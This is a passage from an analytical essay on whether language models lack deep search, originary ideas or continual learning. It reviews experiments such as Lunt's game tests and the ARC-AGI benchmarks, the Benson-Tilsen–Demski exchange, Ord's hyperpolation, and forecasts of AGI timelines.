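Lunt proposed such a test, using randomly generated games so that nothing learned from chess or Go would help. A position in one of these games is a string of n zeros and ones. On each turn a player chooses between two moves, and a short set of rules determines the next position. The model has to decide whether the first player can force a win within a given number of moves. Lunt thought AlphaGo Zero could learn to dominate such games, but that a language model would so obviously fail that there was no point running the experiment.

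The examiners would need to choose the size of the game carefully. With n = 20 there are only about a million positions, so a short program can work backward from the winning position and find the answer almost immediately. A language model that can write and run code would pass without learning anything about strategy. With n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ positions, so the examiners would usually be unable to work out the right answer themselves. They could have the players compete against one another instead.

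The games would also need patterns worth learning. Lunt's *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* points out that most random rules would produce chaos, as if chess pieces moved differently in every position. It also argues that no program can measure how complicated the best strategy is for every possible game, since that program could find the shortest description of any text, which is provably impossible. But a test doesn't need a perfect measure, so its designers could train a self-play program on each candidate game and keep the games at which it improves steadily over a long period.

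For a pilot experiment, Lunt used six board games instead. Three were familiar (chess, Go on a small board and Connect 4), and Lunt invented a new game to resemble each of them. The six players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and five people who took turns as a single player. Each player played every other player once at each game. A win was worth 1 point and a draw half a point, so a player could score at most 10 on a familiar game and its new counterpart combined.

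| Player | Chess and its variant | Go and its variant | Connect 4 and its variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| People | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |

Lunt had predicted that the models would do worse against people at complex games than at simple ones, and they did. Among their striking mistakes, GPT-4.1 once lost its queen to an opponent who had only a king left. A second prediction, that the models would differ less from one another at complex games, received weak support. A third, that the models would have a particular advantage at the familiar games, failed.

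These results are very noisy, with only one game per pairing. At the new version of Connect 4, the people scored 1 point out of 5, less than the program that moved at random. GPT-5 also got twice as many points as GPT-4.1 at chess and its variant, so the scores do not show that the models had stopped improving at complex games. When a commenter raised this, Lunt replied that shallow thinking helps in complex games too. If so, better scores at complex games cannot show that deep thinking has improved, and the experiment does not separate the two kinds of thinking.

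A single game is also a poor test of deep thinking in people. Beginners at an unfamiliar game seem to look only a few moves ahead and follow simple goals, and Lunt notes that nobody becomes a grandmaster after one game. Lunt would have preferred each player to play a hundred times, but thought this was pointless because the models could not learn from the practice.

Other researchers have automated parts of such a test. *Measuring General Intelligence* (2025) had a language model invent games and write the code for them, then trained an opponent for each game through self-play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won only 7% to 9% of their games, while models trained to reason at length won 31% to 36%. The comparison comes close to Lunt's contrast between training and running, because the opponents had practiced while the language models had only read the rules. But people who had only read the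 rules might also lose most of their games, and the models tested are now well out of date.

Repeated play is a better test because it shows whether a player discovers anything. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they learned from the experience. That supports Lunt's view that current models do not do during use what AlphaGo Zero did during training. But the test measures learning from practice, and a model could be bad at that and still be good at finding new ideas within a single attempt.

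## Is having new ideas a separate ability from combining old ones?

Like Lunt, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that language models lack an ability people have, but he thinks it is the ability to originate ideas rather than a demanding kind of search. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written exchange from July 2025, he defends this view against Abram Demski, who expects much faster progress toward AGI. Both consider AGI dangerous and want companies to stop trying to build it.

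### Originary ideas

An idea is originary when a mind arrives at it on its own instead of copying it, even if others had it first. A student who works out alone that there are infinitely many primes has an originary idea, even though Euclid proved this more than 2,000 years ago. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a small child who forms the concept of a chair largely unaided and then learns the word "chair" for it. Benson-Tilsen says that language models and image generators do not learn this way.

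One commenter pointed out that very few people ever extend human knowledge, and suggested that AI might just need more attempts. Benson-Tilsen replied that almost all children can originate ideas, and that adults rarely discover anything new to the world because earlier people already found the easy things. If Benson-Tilsen is right, human intelligence tests would miss this ability, since factor analysis cannot detect what everyone shares.

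Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence depends on several algorithmic ideas, and that people have found only a few of them. Evolution found them through an enormous search that selected for success over whole lives. A small genetic change that makes people think better over 20 years tends to spread, whether it affects mental steps that take half a second or projects that take five years. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks, so Benson-Tilsen expects their systems to have uneven abilities.

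Benson-Tilsen also doubts that models can learn the missing ideas from text, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out most of the failed attempts and hunches that led to them. This argument was stronger before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale, because models trained that way also learn from their own attempts. Demski expects models will eventually have to invent new abstractions in their chains of thought to keep getting better at proving theorems.

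### From more tasks to novel tasks

Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the usual case for short timelines in three steps. First, AI can now do many tasks it could not do before. Second, it may still be bad at truly novel ones. Third, the range of tasks it can do keeps growing, so current research will soon produce systems that succeed at novel tasks too. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies this last step.

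Benson-Tilsen expects AI to keep improving through a series of new ideas whose timing nobody can predict. Vehicles improved in the same way, becoming far more powerful only because people invented other kinds of engine. If the number of horses pulling a carriage had doubled from one to two to four to eight, that trend would not have shown that horses would soon pull a skyscraper.

In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes a "missing update". When a language model writes fluently about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, people conclude that the model is more intelligent than they expected. They should also conclude that such writing takes less intelligence than they thought. Fluency is good evidence that a person can recognize the same structures in an unfamiliar setting, but much weaker evidence that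 a model can.

Demski agreed with much of this. In Demski's experience, models explained textbook category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes when a question departed from the textbook. They also needed far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge would accomplish much more. Demski denied that these weaknesses were fundamental.

### Training methods and their ceilings

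Demski began with a simple argument. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would be no coincidence, because the models learned from text that people wrote. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as stated, and replied that developers had already changed what limits their models twice:

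| Main training method | Arrival | Limit, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | GPT-1, June 2018 | What people can produce in large amounts |
| Learning from human ratings | ChatGPT, November 2022 | How well people can tell better answers from worse ones |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | First reasoning models, September 2024 | What a program can grade |

Each limit is higher than the one before it. Most people can recognize a better essay than they could write, and a program can check a proof that no person could have found. The third limit is therefore far above human performance, at least for tasks whose results can be checked.

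This is a good reply to the claim that models can't do better than their data, but a weaker one to Benson-Tilsen's main question, because it does not show that the next change in training will supply the missing ideas. Benson-Tilsen compares the problem to predicting when people will finish the first bridge. A bridge is much more likely if engineers are hard at work on it, but to say that it will take a few years, you also need to know how much they still have to figure out.

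### Deductive and inductive closure

Demski also argues that AI could go a very long way by combining what people already know. The deductive closure of human knowledge is everything that follows from it by logic. Suppose three papers each report one fact:

1. A certain fungus dies without a working copy of an enzyme.
2. A certain chemical stops that enzyme from working.
3. The sap of a certain plant contains enough of the chemical to do so.

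The first two facts imply that the chemical kills the fungus. Together with the third, they imply that the sap does too, although none of the papers mentions this. The closure contains every conclusion that someone could reach by continuing this way. Demski thinks that an AI that could reach all of them would outdo every human expert on questions that depend on expertise, and would already be dangerous.

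The inductive closure adds general rules inferred from examples. If a function gives 4 for 1, 7 for 2 and 16 for 5, the obvious rule is 3x + 1. That rule implies that the function gives 31 for 10, and such conclusions can serve as evidence for further rules. Demski cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code.

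Unlike deduction, induction does not force a single answer. The rule 3x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 5) fits the same three examples as 3x + 1, but gives 391 for 10 instead of 31. The inductive closure therefore depends on which rules a mind finds natural. Benson-Tilsen could say that originating ideas partly means finding new rules natural, but instead replied that the models in the experiment had only attached a name to concepts they already had. Demski thought this reply was like a God-of-the-gaps argument, because a critic can always decide that only what AI has not done yet counts as originating ideas.

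The deductive closure is also a poor way to separate new ideas from old ones in mathematics. The closure of the accepted axioms contains every theorem that follows from them, including those that took centuries and new theories to prove. Mathematicians invent concepts largely because nobody could find the proofs by combining axioms blindly. So an AI that could reach the whole closure in practice would either have good ideas of its own or not need them. Demski notes a similar problem at the other extreme. If human knowledge means only what people have written down, a calculator is creative whenever it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

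### Learning language from a child's share of data

People learn from far less language than language models do. Demski once took this as a sign that transformers cannot represent human concepts and have to memorize many cases that a person would cover with one generalization. The BabyLM Challenge changed Demski's mind. Its entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the architecture and training on the data more times, they reached roughly the competence of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

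Benson-Tilsen asked what this proved, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, so a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level on the same amount of data. That is possible, but the experiment did not test it. BabyLM is evidence against the claim that transformers always need vastly more text than people to learn a language. It provides little evidence about having new ideas, because a child could learn to speak well by copying.

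### Fixing flaws one at a time

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. AI safety researchers often complain that optimists propose a separate fix for each danger and never ask what the next one will be. To Bagiński, Demski seemed to treat the flaws of language models the same way, proposing a fix for each one Benson-Tilsen named without expecting others to turn up.

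Demski answered that failure has different consequences in capability research and safety research. If a capability researcher's idea fails, the researcher can try another, so capability researchers can succeed without understanding intelligence in general. Safety researchers need to foresee problems, because once an AI is powerful enough, the first problem they miss may kill everyone. Demski added that safety researchers need not fix every flaw themselves if AI can take over the research first.

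Bagiński replied that unlimited attempts help only with unlimited time. If the flaws share an underlying cause, researchers could fix them one after another for decades without reaching it, and the dispute was about 2030. Demski thought that researchers who fixed enough flaws might notice the pattern and so find the cause. Both points are sound, and the date depends on how many flaws remain and how long each takes to fix.​

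By Demski's count, a major change in training arrives about every two years, which leaves time for only one or two more before AI assistants speed up the research. Demski put the chance of AI that beats people at almost everything by July 2030 at no more than 10% if only the amount of computation changed, which was on course to grow 568-fold. The forecast therefore depends heavily on new methods. By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from 50% to about 30%, but Benson-Tilsen still did not see what justified even the lower estimate.

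### Producing ideas and judging them

The early-2025 post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* draws a different division, between producing thoughts and judging them, which may be easier to test. Thane Ruthenis makes a related argument in *A Bear Case* (2025), that language models are bad at recognizing good ideas. When people find a model's brainstorming brilliant, they have often picked out the good suggestions themselves. Picking the best of 1,000 suggestions takes only about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), but without those bits the list is nearly worthless. Ruthenis says this flaw is not easy to fix, although the small number makes it look easy and it has looked that way since at least GPT-3.5. He also argues that language models lack real agency and generality altogether.

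Suppose a model produces 3,000 ideas, of which 1 in 1,000 is good, and a judge accepts every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. The judge accepts 3 good ideas and about 30 bad ones, so only 9% of the accepted ideas are good. Making either part ten times better raises this to about 50%:

| | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3 | 30 | 9% |
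| Good ideas ten times as common | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Judge accepts a tenth as many bad ideas | 3 | 3 | 50% |

We therefore can't tell from the share of good ideas which part improved. Researchers can still test the judge separately by giving it ideas whose worth they already know.

This division also implies that progress will be uneven across fields. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify proofs almost perfectly, so even a mediocre producer can succeed with enough attempts. No such program exists for evaluating theories of history. Ruthenis therefore expected reinforcement learning not to generalize much beyond areas where checking is easy. Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot assess whether a theorem or a new concept is interesting.

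### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, offers a geometric version of the division between old and new. Imagine that each known example is a point in a space:

- Interpolation estimates what happens at a new point that is a weighted average of known points, with no negative weights.
- Extrapolation allows negative weights, provided that all the weights still add up to 1.
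- Hyperpolation covers every point that no such weights can reach.

If the known points are (0, 0) and (4, 0), then (1, 0) is an interpolation, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The point (6, 0) is an extrapolation, with weights of −0.5 and 1.5. The point (2, 3) requires hyperpolation, because every weighted sum of the known points has 0 as its second coordinate.

Data can sometimes support a guess about a direction in which nothing has been measured. Suppose that measurements along the line y = 1 follow the curve √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²), the equation of a cone, which predicts a value of 5 at the point (3, 4). Someone might guess the cone after seeing the curved edge of a lamp's light on a wall and realizing that the lamp must be sending out a cone of light. The guess could be wrong, because a surface that doesn't depend on y also fits the data, and it predicts about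 3.2 at the same point. Ord prefers the cone because it is simpler than the slice that the data came from.

Ord suggests that AI systems lack fundamental creativity because they are bad at hyperpolation. Part of the evidence in 2024 was that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science, which is no longer true. Ord also describes an exception: some models turn a photograph into a short video, and so hyperpolate from one moment into the dimension of time. They learned to do this from many images paired with the videos that followed, presumably by interpolating and extrapolating among them. One kind of generalization can therefore produce another, and whether a system is doing something new depends on whether we look at its training or at a single task.

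The geometry is also hard to apply to real data because new points almost never count as interpolations when there are many dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) proves that this is true unless the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If 100 points are scattered evenly at random, a new point has a 99/101 chance, or about 98%, of falling between the lowest and highest values on any one dimension. The chance that it does so on all of 1,000 dimensions is (99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Models that handle new photographs well are therefore nearly always extrapolating, at least if every pixel counts as a dimension.

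A small change in the known data can also turn hyperpolation into extrapolation. In the earlier example, adding one known point at (2, 0.001) makes (2, 3) an extrapolation, although we have learned almost nothing about the new direction. Ord raises this issue and suggests extending the definitions to curved spaces, which might describe real data better. But there is no agreed way to map the space of ideas, so the scheme cannot yet classify a scientific discovery.

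### What each of them predicted

These writers mean different things by advanced AI, so the dates they give for it are not directly comparable. In the earlier post, Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that changes the world the way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out.

| Forecaster | Prediction | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, earlier post | AGI, with a probability of 3% to 10% | Within 10 to 15 years |
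| Benson-Tilsen, earlier post | AGI, median date | About 2075 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | Less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work leads to AGI | 2030 |
| Demski, 2025 | About a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion | Before 2030 |
| Ruthenis, 2025 | A new approach leads to AGI, after language models fail to | Probably the 2030s; 5 to 15 years as a rough guess |

The title of the post on producing and judging thoughts calls timelines of ten years or less unlikely, and Ord gives no date.

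Benson-Tilsen also predicted that in the next few years language models probably would not come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. Ruthenis predicted that reports of AI innovating by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, but warned that solving mathematics might invalidate the whole forecast. The proofs AI found in 2026 have already refuted Ruthenis's prediction about innovation, at least for mathematics. They are weaker evidence against Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts, because a proof can be new without introducing a concept that mathematicians go on to use.

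### Can novelty be measured?

Google DeepMind's framework leaves creativity out of its ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues explain that people usually call a product creative if it is novel and of high quality, but quality is subjective, varies by field, and is especially hard to judge when something is entirely new. Novelty and quality may also be features of intelligent behavior in general, in which case creativity is not a separate ability that can be measured. Burnell's team would instead test abilities that creativity relies on, including knowledge, problem solving and the flexibility to come up with many different ideas. A system could do well on all of these and still never have an important idea, so the tests would not settle Benson-Tilsen's claim.

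The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, made the opposite choice. Creativity is one of the nine scales on which it compares AI with people. The lower levels depend on whether a system's products are valuable, novel and surprising, while the higher ones depend on its intentions and its ability to assess itself and adapt. A system could therefore make a historic discovery without meeting the criteria for the top level. The OECD acknowledges that no comprehensive benchmark for AI creativity exists.

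Experts can rate ideas instead, but their ratings can change once someone tries the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang followed up an experiment in which experts had rated a language model's research proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a proposal from a person or from the model. Each spent over 100 hours carrying out the proposal and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, even on novelty, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. The study covered only research on language processing, and the model that wrote the proposals is now well out of date.

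Even a perfect rating of novelty would not show whether an idea was originary. As Ord points out, a painting seems less creative once we learn that the artist had seen hundreds like it, and language models have seen more than any person can check. Researchers could control for this by removing a known idea from the training data and testing whether the model reinvents it. Benson-Tilsen says that seeing a model create interesting concepts in this originary way would substantially shorten the forecast, and mentions rediscovering Cantor's diagonal argument from scratch. Georg Cantor used that argument to prove that no list can contain every real number. Suppose someone offers a list that begins like this:

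| Position | Number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.**5**172… |
| 2 | 0.3**3**08… |
| 3 | 0.71**4**6… |
| 4 | 0.902**1**… |

Adding 1 to each digit on the diagonal gives 0.6452…, which differs from the first number on the list in the first digit, from the second number in the second digit, and so on. To run the test, researchers would have to remove Cantor's proof and the many later arguments that use the same trick from the training data, then train a large model from scratch. They would also have to repeat the test with other ideas, because one success could be luck and one failure could mean only that they chose a hard idea.

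## Is learning from experience the missing ability?

Nearly every job requires people to get better with practice. Some forecasters think this is the ability language models lack. They call it continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a company has deployed a system.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

A model that translates a letter from French uses a skill it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. If a user explains an invented card game and the model then plays it, the rules are only in its context window, and the model loses them when the session ends.

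For a change to last, either the weights must change or the model must be able to look the information up next time.

| | Example | Where the information is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a skill | Translating a letter | Weights | Until the developer changes or replaces the model |
| Adapting within a session | Playing a game the user has just explained | Context window and stored intermediate results | Until the session ends or the software cuts the text |
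| Keeping notes | Reading a file of a client's preferences before each job | A file outside the model | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Further training | Editing better after practice on a thousand edits | Weights | Until later training overwrites it |

In people, practice changes the brain itself, usually without anyone deciding what to record.

Developers could in principle keep training a model while customers use it. But the same weights serve many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can ruin performance on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Customers also usually share one set of weights, so teaching the model that one client likes short sentences affects everyone else, unless the company keeps separate weights for that client.

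### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in terms of learning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarizes his definition as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. Being good at a task is not enough to meet this definition. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not have learned checkers.

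Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks. In a much simplified form, a system's credit for mastering one task is

D/(P + E),

where D is how far the task departs from what the system has met before, P is the relevant knowledge built into it, and E is its relevant experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with D = 100, and both start with P = 10. If the first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 90, their credits are 100/20 = 5 and 100/100 = 1. The first counts as five times as intelligent on that task, although both end up equally good at it.

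Nobody can measure E properly for a language model, because its training data may contain thousands of similar tasks. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that require very little prior knowledge and that a solver should not have seen before.

### Three versions of the ARC-AGI test

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

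| Version | People | AI at first | Best AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Ordinary people solve most puzzles | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | 0% for plain language models, single digits for reasoning models | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | People solved every game | Below 1% | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% if the model keeps its reasoning between moves |

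Larger language models did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for years, until models trained to reason at length did well. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. In a comment that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet calls the test the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible, so a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt, while a pass shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence.

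ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. Reasoning models did badly on it when ARC Prize (2025) launched it, but by July 2026 the best were above 90%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Small systems also improved in ARC Prize's yearly contest, where the winning score rose from 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91% in December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard. Such a small model can't have much general ability, so a moderate score on these puzzles is weak evidence of it.

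### Learning the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, infer the goal, build an internal model of how the game works, and plan (Chollet, 2026). This is much closer to learning from experience, because players have to find the evidence for themselves.

The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. A system's score on a level is (human actions/AI actions)², up to a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% even though it finished the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the human figure at first came from the second-best of ten new players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under this demanding standard, one unlucky early choice could dominate a score. The foundation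 now uses the median player among those who finished the level. This makes high scores easier to get, but the effect is far too small to explain the later rise. If the median player needs twice as many actions as the second-best, the same AI performance scores at most four times as much, which would raise the best score at launch from 0.37% to about 1.5%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a clear pattern in early failures, based on an analysis of 160 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored below 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should line up the container and dip it to reproduce a target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout.

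Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet thought at the launch that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. Within months, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as expected and moved the AGI forecast earlier.

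Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward the notes it writes but loses its private reasoning after each move. Letting it keep that reasoning makes a large difference:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

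OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and nobody built them for the test.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how much memory within a session matters. In the standard setup, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, including none. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares it with about 500 members of the public. When Astra kept its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

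The best run still cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. The comparison also counts only experience within the game, not what Astra learned in training, so we don't know how efficient Astra is by Chollet's full definition.

Training aimed at this sort of game could explain some of the gains. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says these results are consistent with training on similar games but don't establish what data Anthropic used, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

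ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 seem to measure different things. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score 82% and 84% on ARC-AGI-2, but 3% and 72% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap may come from the test setup, because ARC Prize lists results from different setups together. If the rest is real, a model can be good at finding a rule in examples but bad at discovering one by exploring.

None of this is continual learning in the forecasters' sense, because Astra kept nothing from one run to the next. AI's success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it can adapt within a session, at least in small games with fixed rules, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can improve over months. Epoch AI's board-game experiment comes closer to testing that, and the models in it showed little sign of improving with practice. ARC Prize plans for the fourth version of its benchmark, due in early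 2027, to test invention instead.

### Patel on learning a job

Dwarkesh Patel based a forecast on language models' lack of lasting learning in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than 100 hours trying to use them for podcast work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks. A new human editor might start no better, but would notice mistakes, learn what the audience likes and improve for months.

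Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away, and the next tries to play after reading the teacher's notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel did find that models adapt within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but what it had learned was gone by the next session.

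Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies gathered far more data on office tasks. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily and quickly as people do. Once AI could do this, he expected its value to jump sharply, because copies of a model could each learn a different job and pool what they had learned.

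Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Patel's examples were unusual. In software engineering, models of the time could not match what a person does in three hours, and nobody needs months of experience for a three-hour task. Greenblatt thought general confusion was usually the bigger limit, and that a little extra training would probably fix Patel's podcasting tasks. Models have since become much better at long tasks, which weakens this reply, because a model's failure to learn from previous days' work matters more once it can do a full day's work.

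### One weakness, several forecasts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, one of its co-founders, described similar weaknesses in interviews with Patel in autumn 2025. Karpathy said you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. People seem to turn a day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and models have no equivalent stage. Karpathy considered these problems solvable but difficult, and put AGI about a decade away.

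Sutskever said that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, while the other does well after 100 hours and is likely to have the better career. He compared models to a more extreme version of the first student. He guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

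Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also thinks language models lack humanlike learning, but expects it to arrive suddenly. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he points out that people invented language, mathematics and technology without an earlier civilization to copy. He infers that the brain uses a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found. Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, so he does not expect them to develop into a system that learns this way. He guesses that once a brain-like system can do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

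Greenblatt's figures show why this could happen so fast. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and Greenblatt expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is over 3,000 lifetimes of computation. An algorithm that learned as much as a person from the same experience, with the same computation, would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt suspects that the first systems to learn this well will need far more computation than a brain, or will learn less from each experience, and either would slow this down.

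| Forecaster | When AI learns as people do | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author of *AI 2027*, replying to Patel | 50% by the end of 2028 | AI is already speeding up its own development |
| Patel, June 2025 | 50% by 2032 | A large jump in AI's value |
| Patel, December 2025 | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years | Gradual improvement, with no runaway leader |
| Karpathy | About a decade, for AGI | Gradual effects on the economy |
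| Sutskever | 5 to 20 years | Possibly very rapid economic growth |
| Byrnes | After researchers find a new kind of algorithm | Superintelligence soon afterward |

These forecasts differ mainly on whether lasting learning can improve gradually. In December 2025, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared it to learning within a session, which GPT-3 could do crudely in 2020 and which developers were still improving. If lasting learning develops the same way, people will see weak versions years before strong ones, but progress in language models will give little warning if Byrnes is right.

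Byrnes's argument also doesn't favor an early date. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding such an algorithm, if one exists. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect a sudden change as late as 2070.

### Can notes and retraining do the job?

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is a longer context window. If a window holds a million tokens and a job produces 50,000 tokens a day, the window can hold 20 working days, or about a month. After that, the software has to drop or summarize some of the earlier material.

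Summaries lose information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement after condensing the session, because the summary left out the reason for the change. A complete record avoids this problem if the model can search it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for a paper in ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a system in which the model writes code to search everything it has seen and done.

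Written guidance can also contain too much of other people's thinking to be good evidence that a model has learned. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with hand-built software, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The developers, rather than the model, had learned the first game. Notes are better evidence of learning when the model decides what to write and then does better on tasks that its notes don't describe.

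Another substitute is frequent retraining. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical company that trains its model further on real work every week, and eventually every day. Something similar already happens on a small scale. The three best entries in ARC Prize's 2025 contest used or built on test-time training, in which a system briefly updates its weights using the examples in a puzzle before answering it. This works because the examples include correct answers. An editor's work usually doesn't come with correct answers, and a client's praise or criticism may arrive weeks later.

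Greenblatt thinks this difference is one of degree. People, like models, learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He expects developers to make up for the remaining gap with more data and computation, and thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as the best people.

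Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether continual learning is just an engineering problem. One suspected that cost and practicality now hold it back more than any technical limit. Another relayed the argument that developers can't turn a system trained by imitation into a continual learner by adding reinforcement learning, and would have to train it differently from the start. If the first reader is right, heavy investment should bring steady progress, and the ability may be only a year or two behind the others.

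Patel has a good argument against expecting both continual learning and ever more training in particular skills. According to *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), developers were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The claim about waste is too strong, because a company can profit from a skill during the year or two before the next method arrives. But the spending suggests that developers were not counting on continual learning to be solved soon.

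In a direct test, researchers would give three copies of a model the same job for six months. One copy would start fresh each day, another would keep its own notes, and the third would keep notes and also get regular retraining. The researchers could then compare each copy's improvement with that of a newly hired person.

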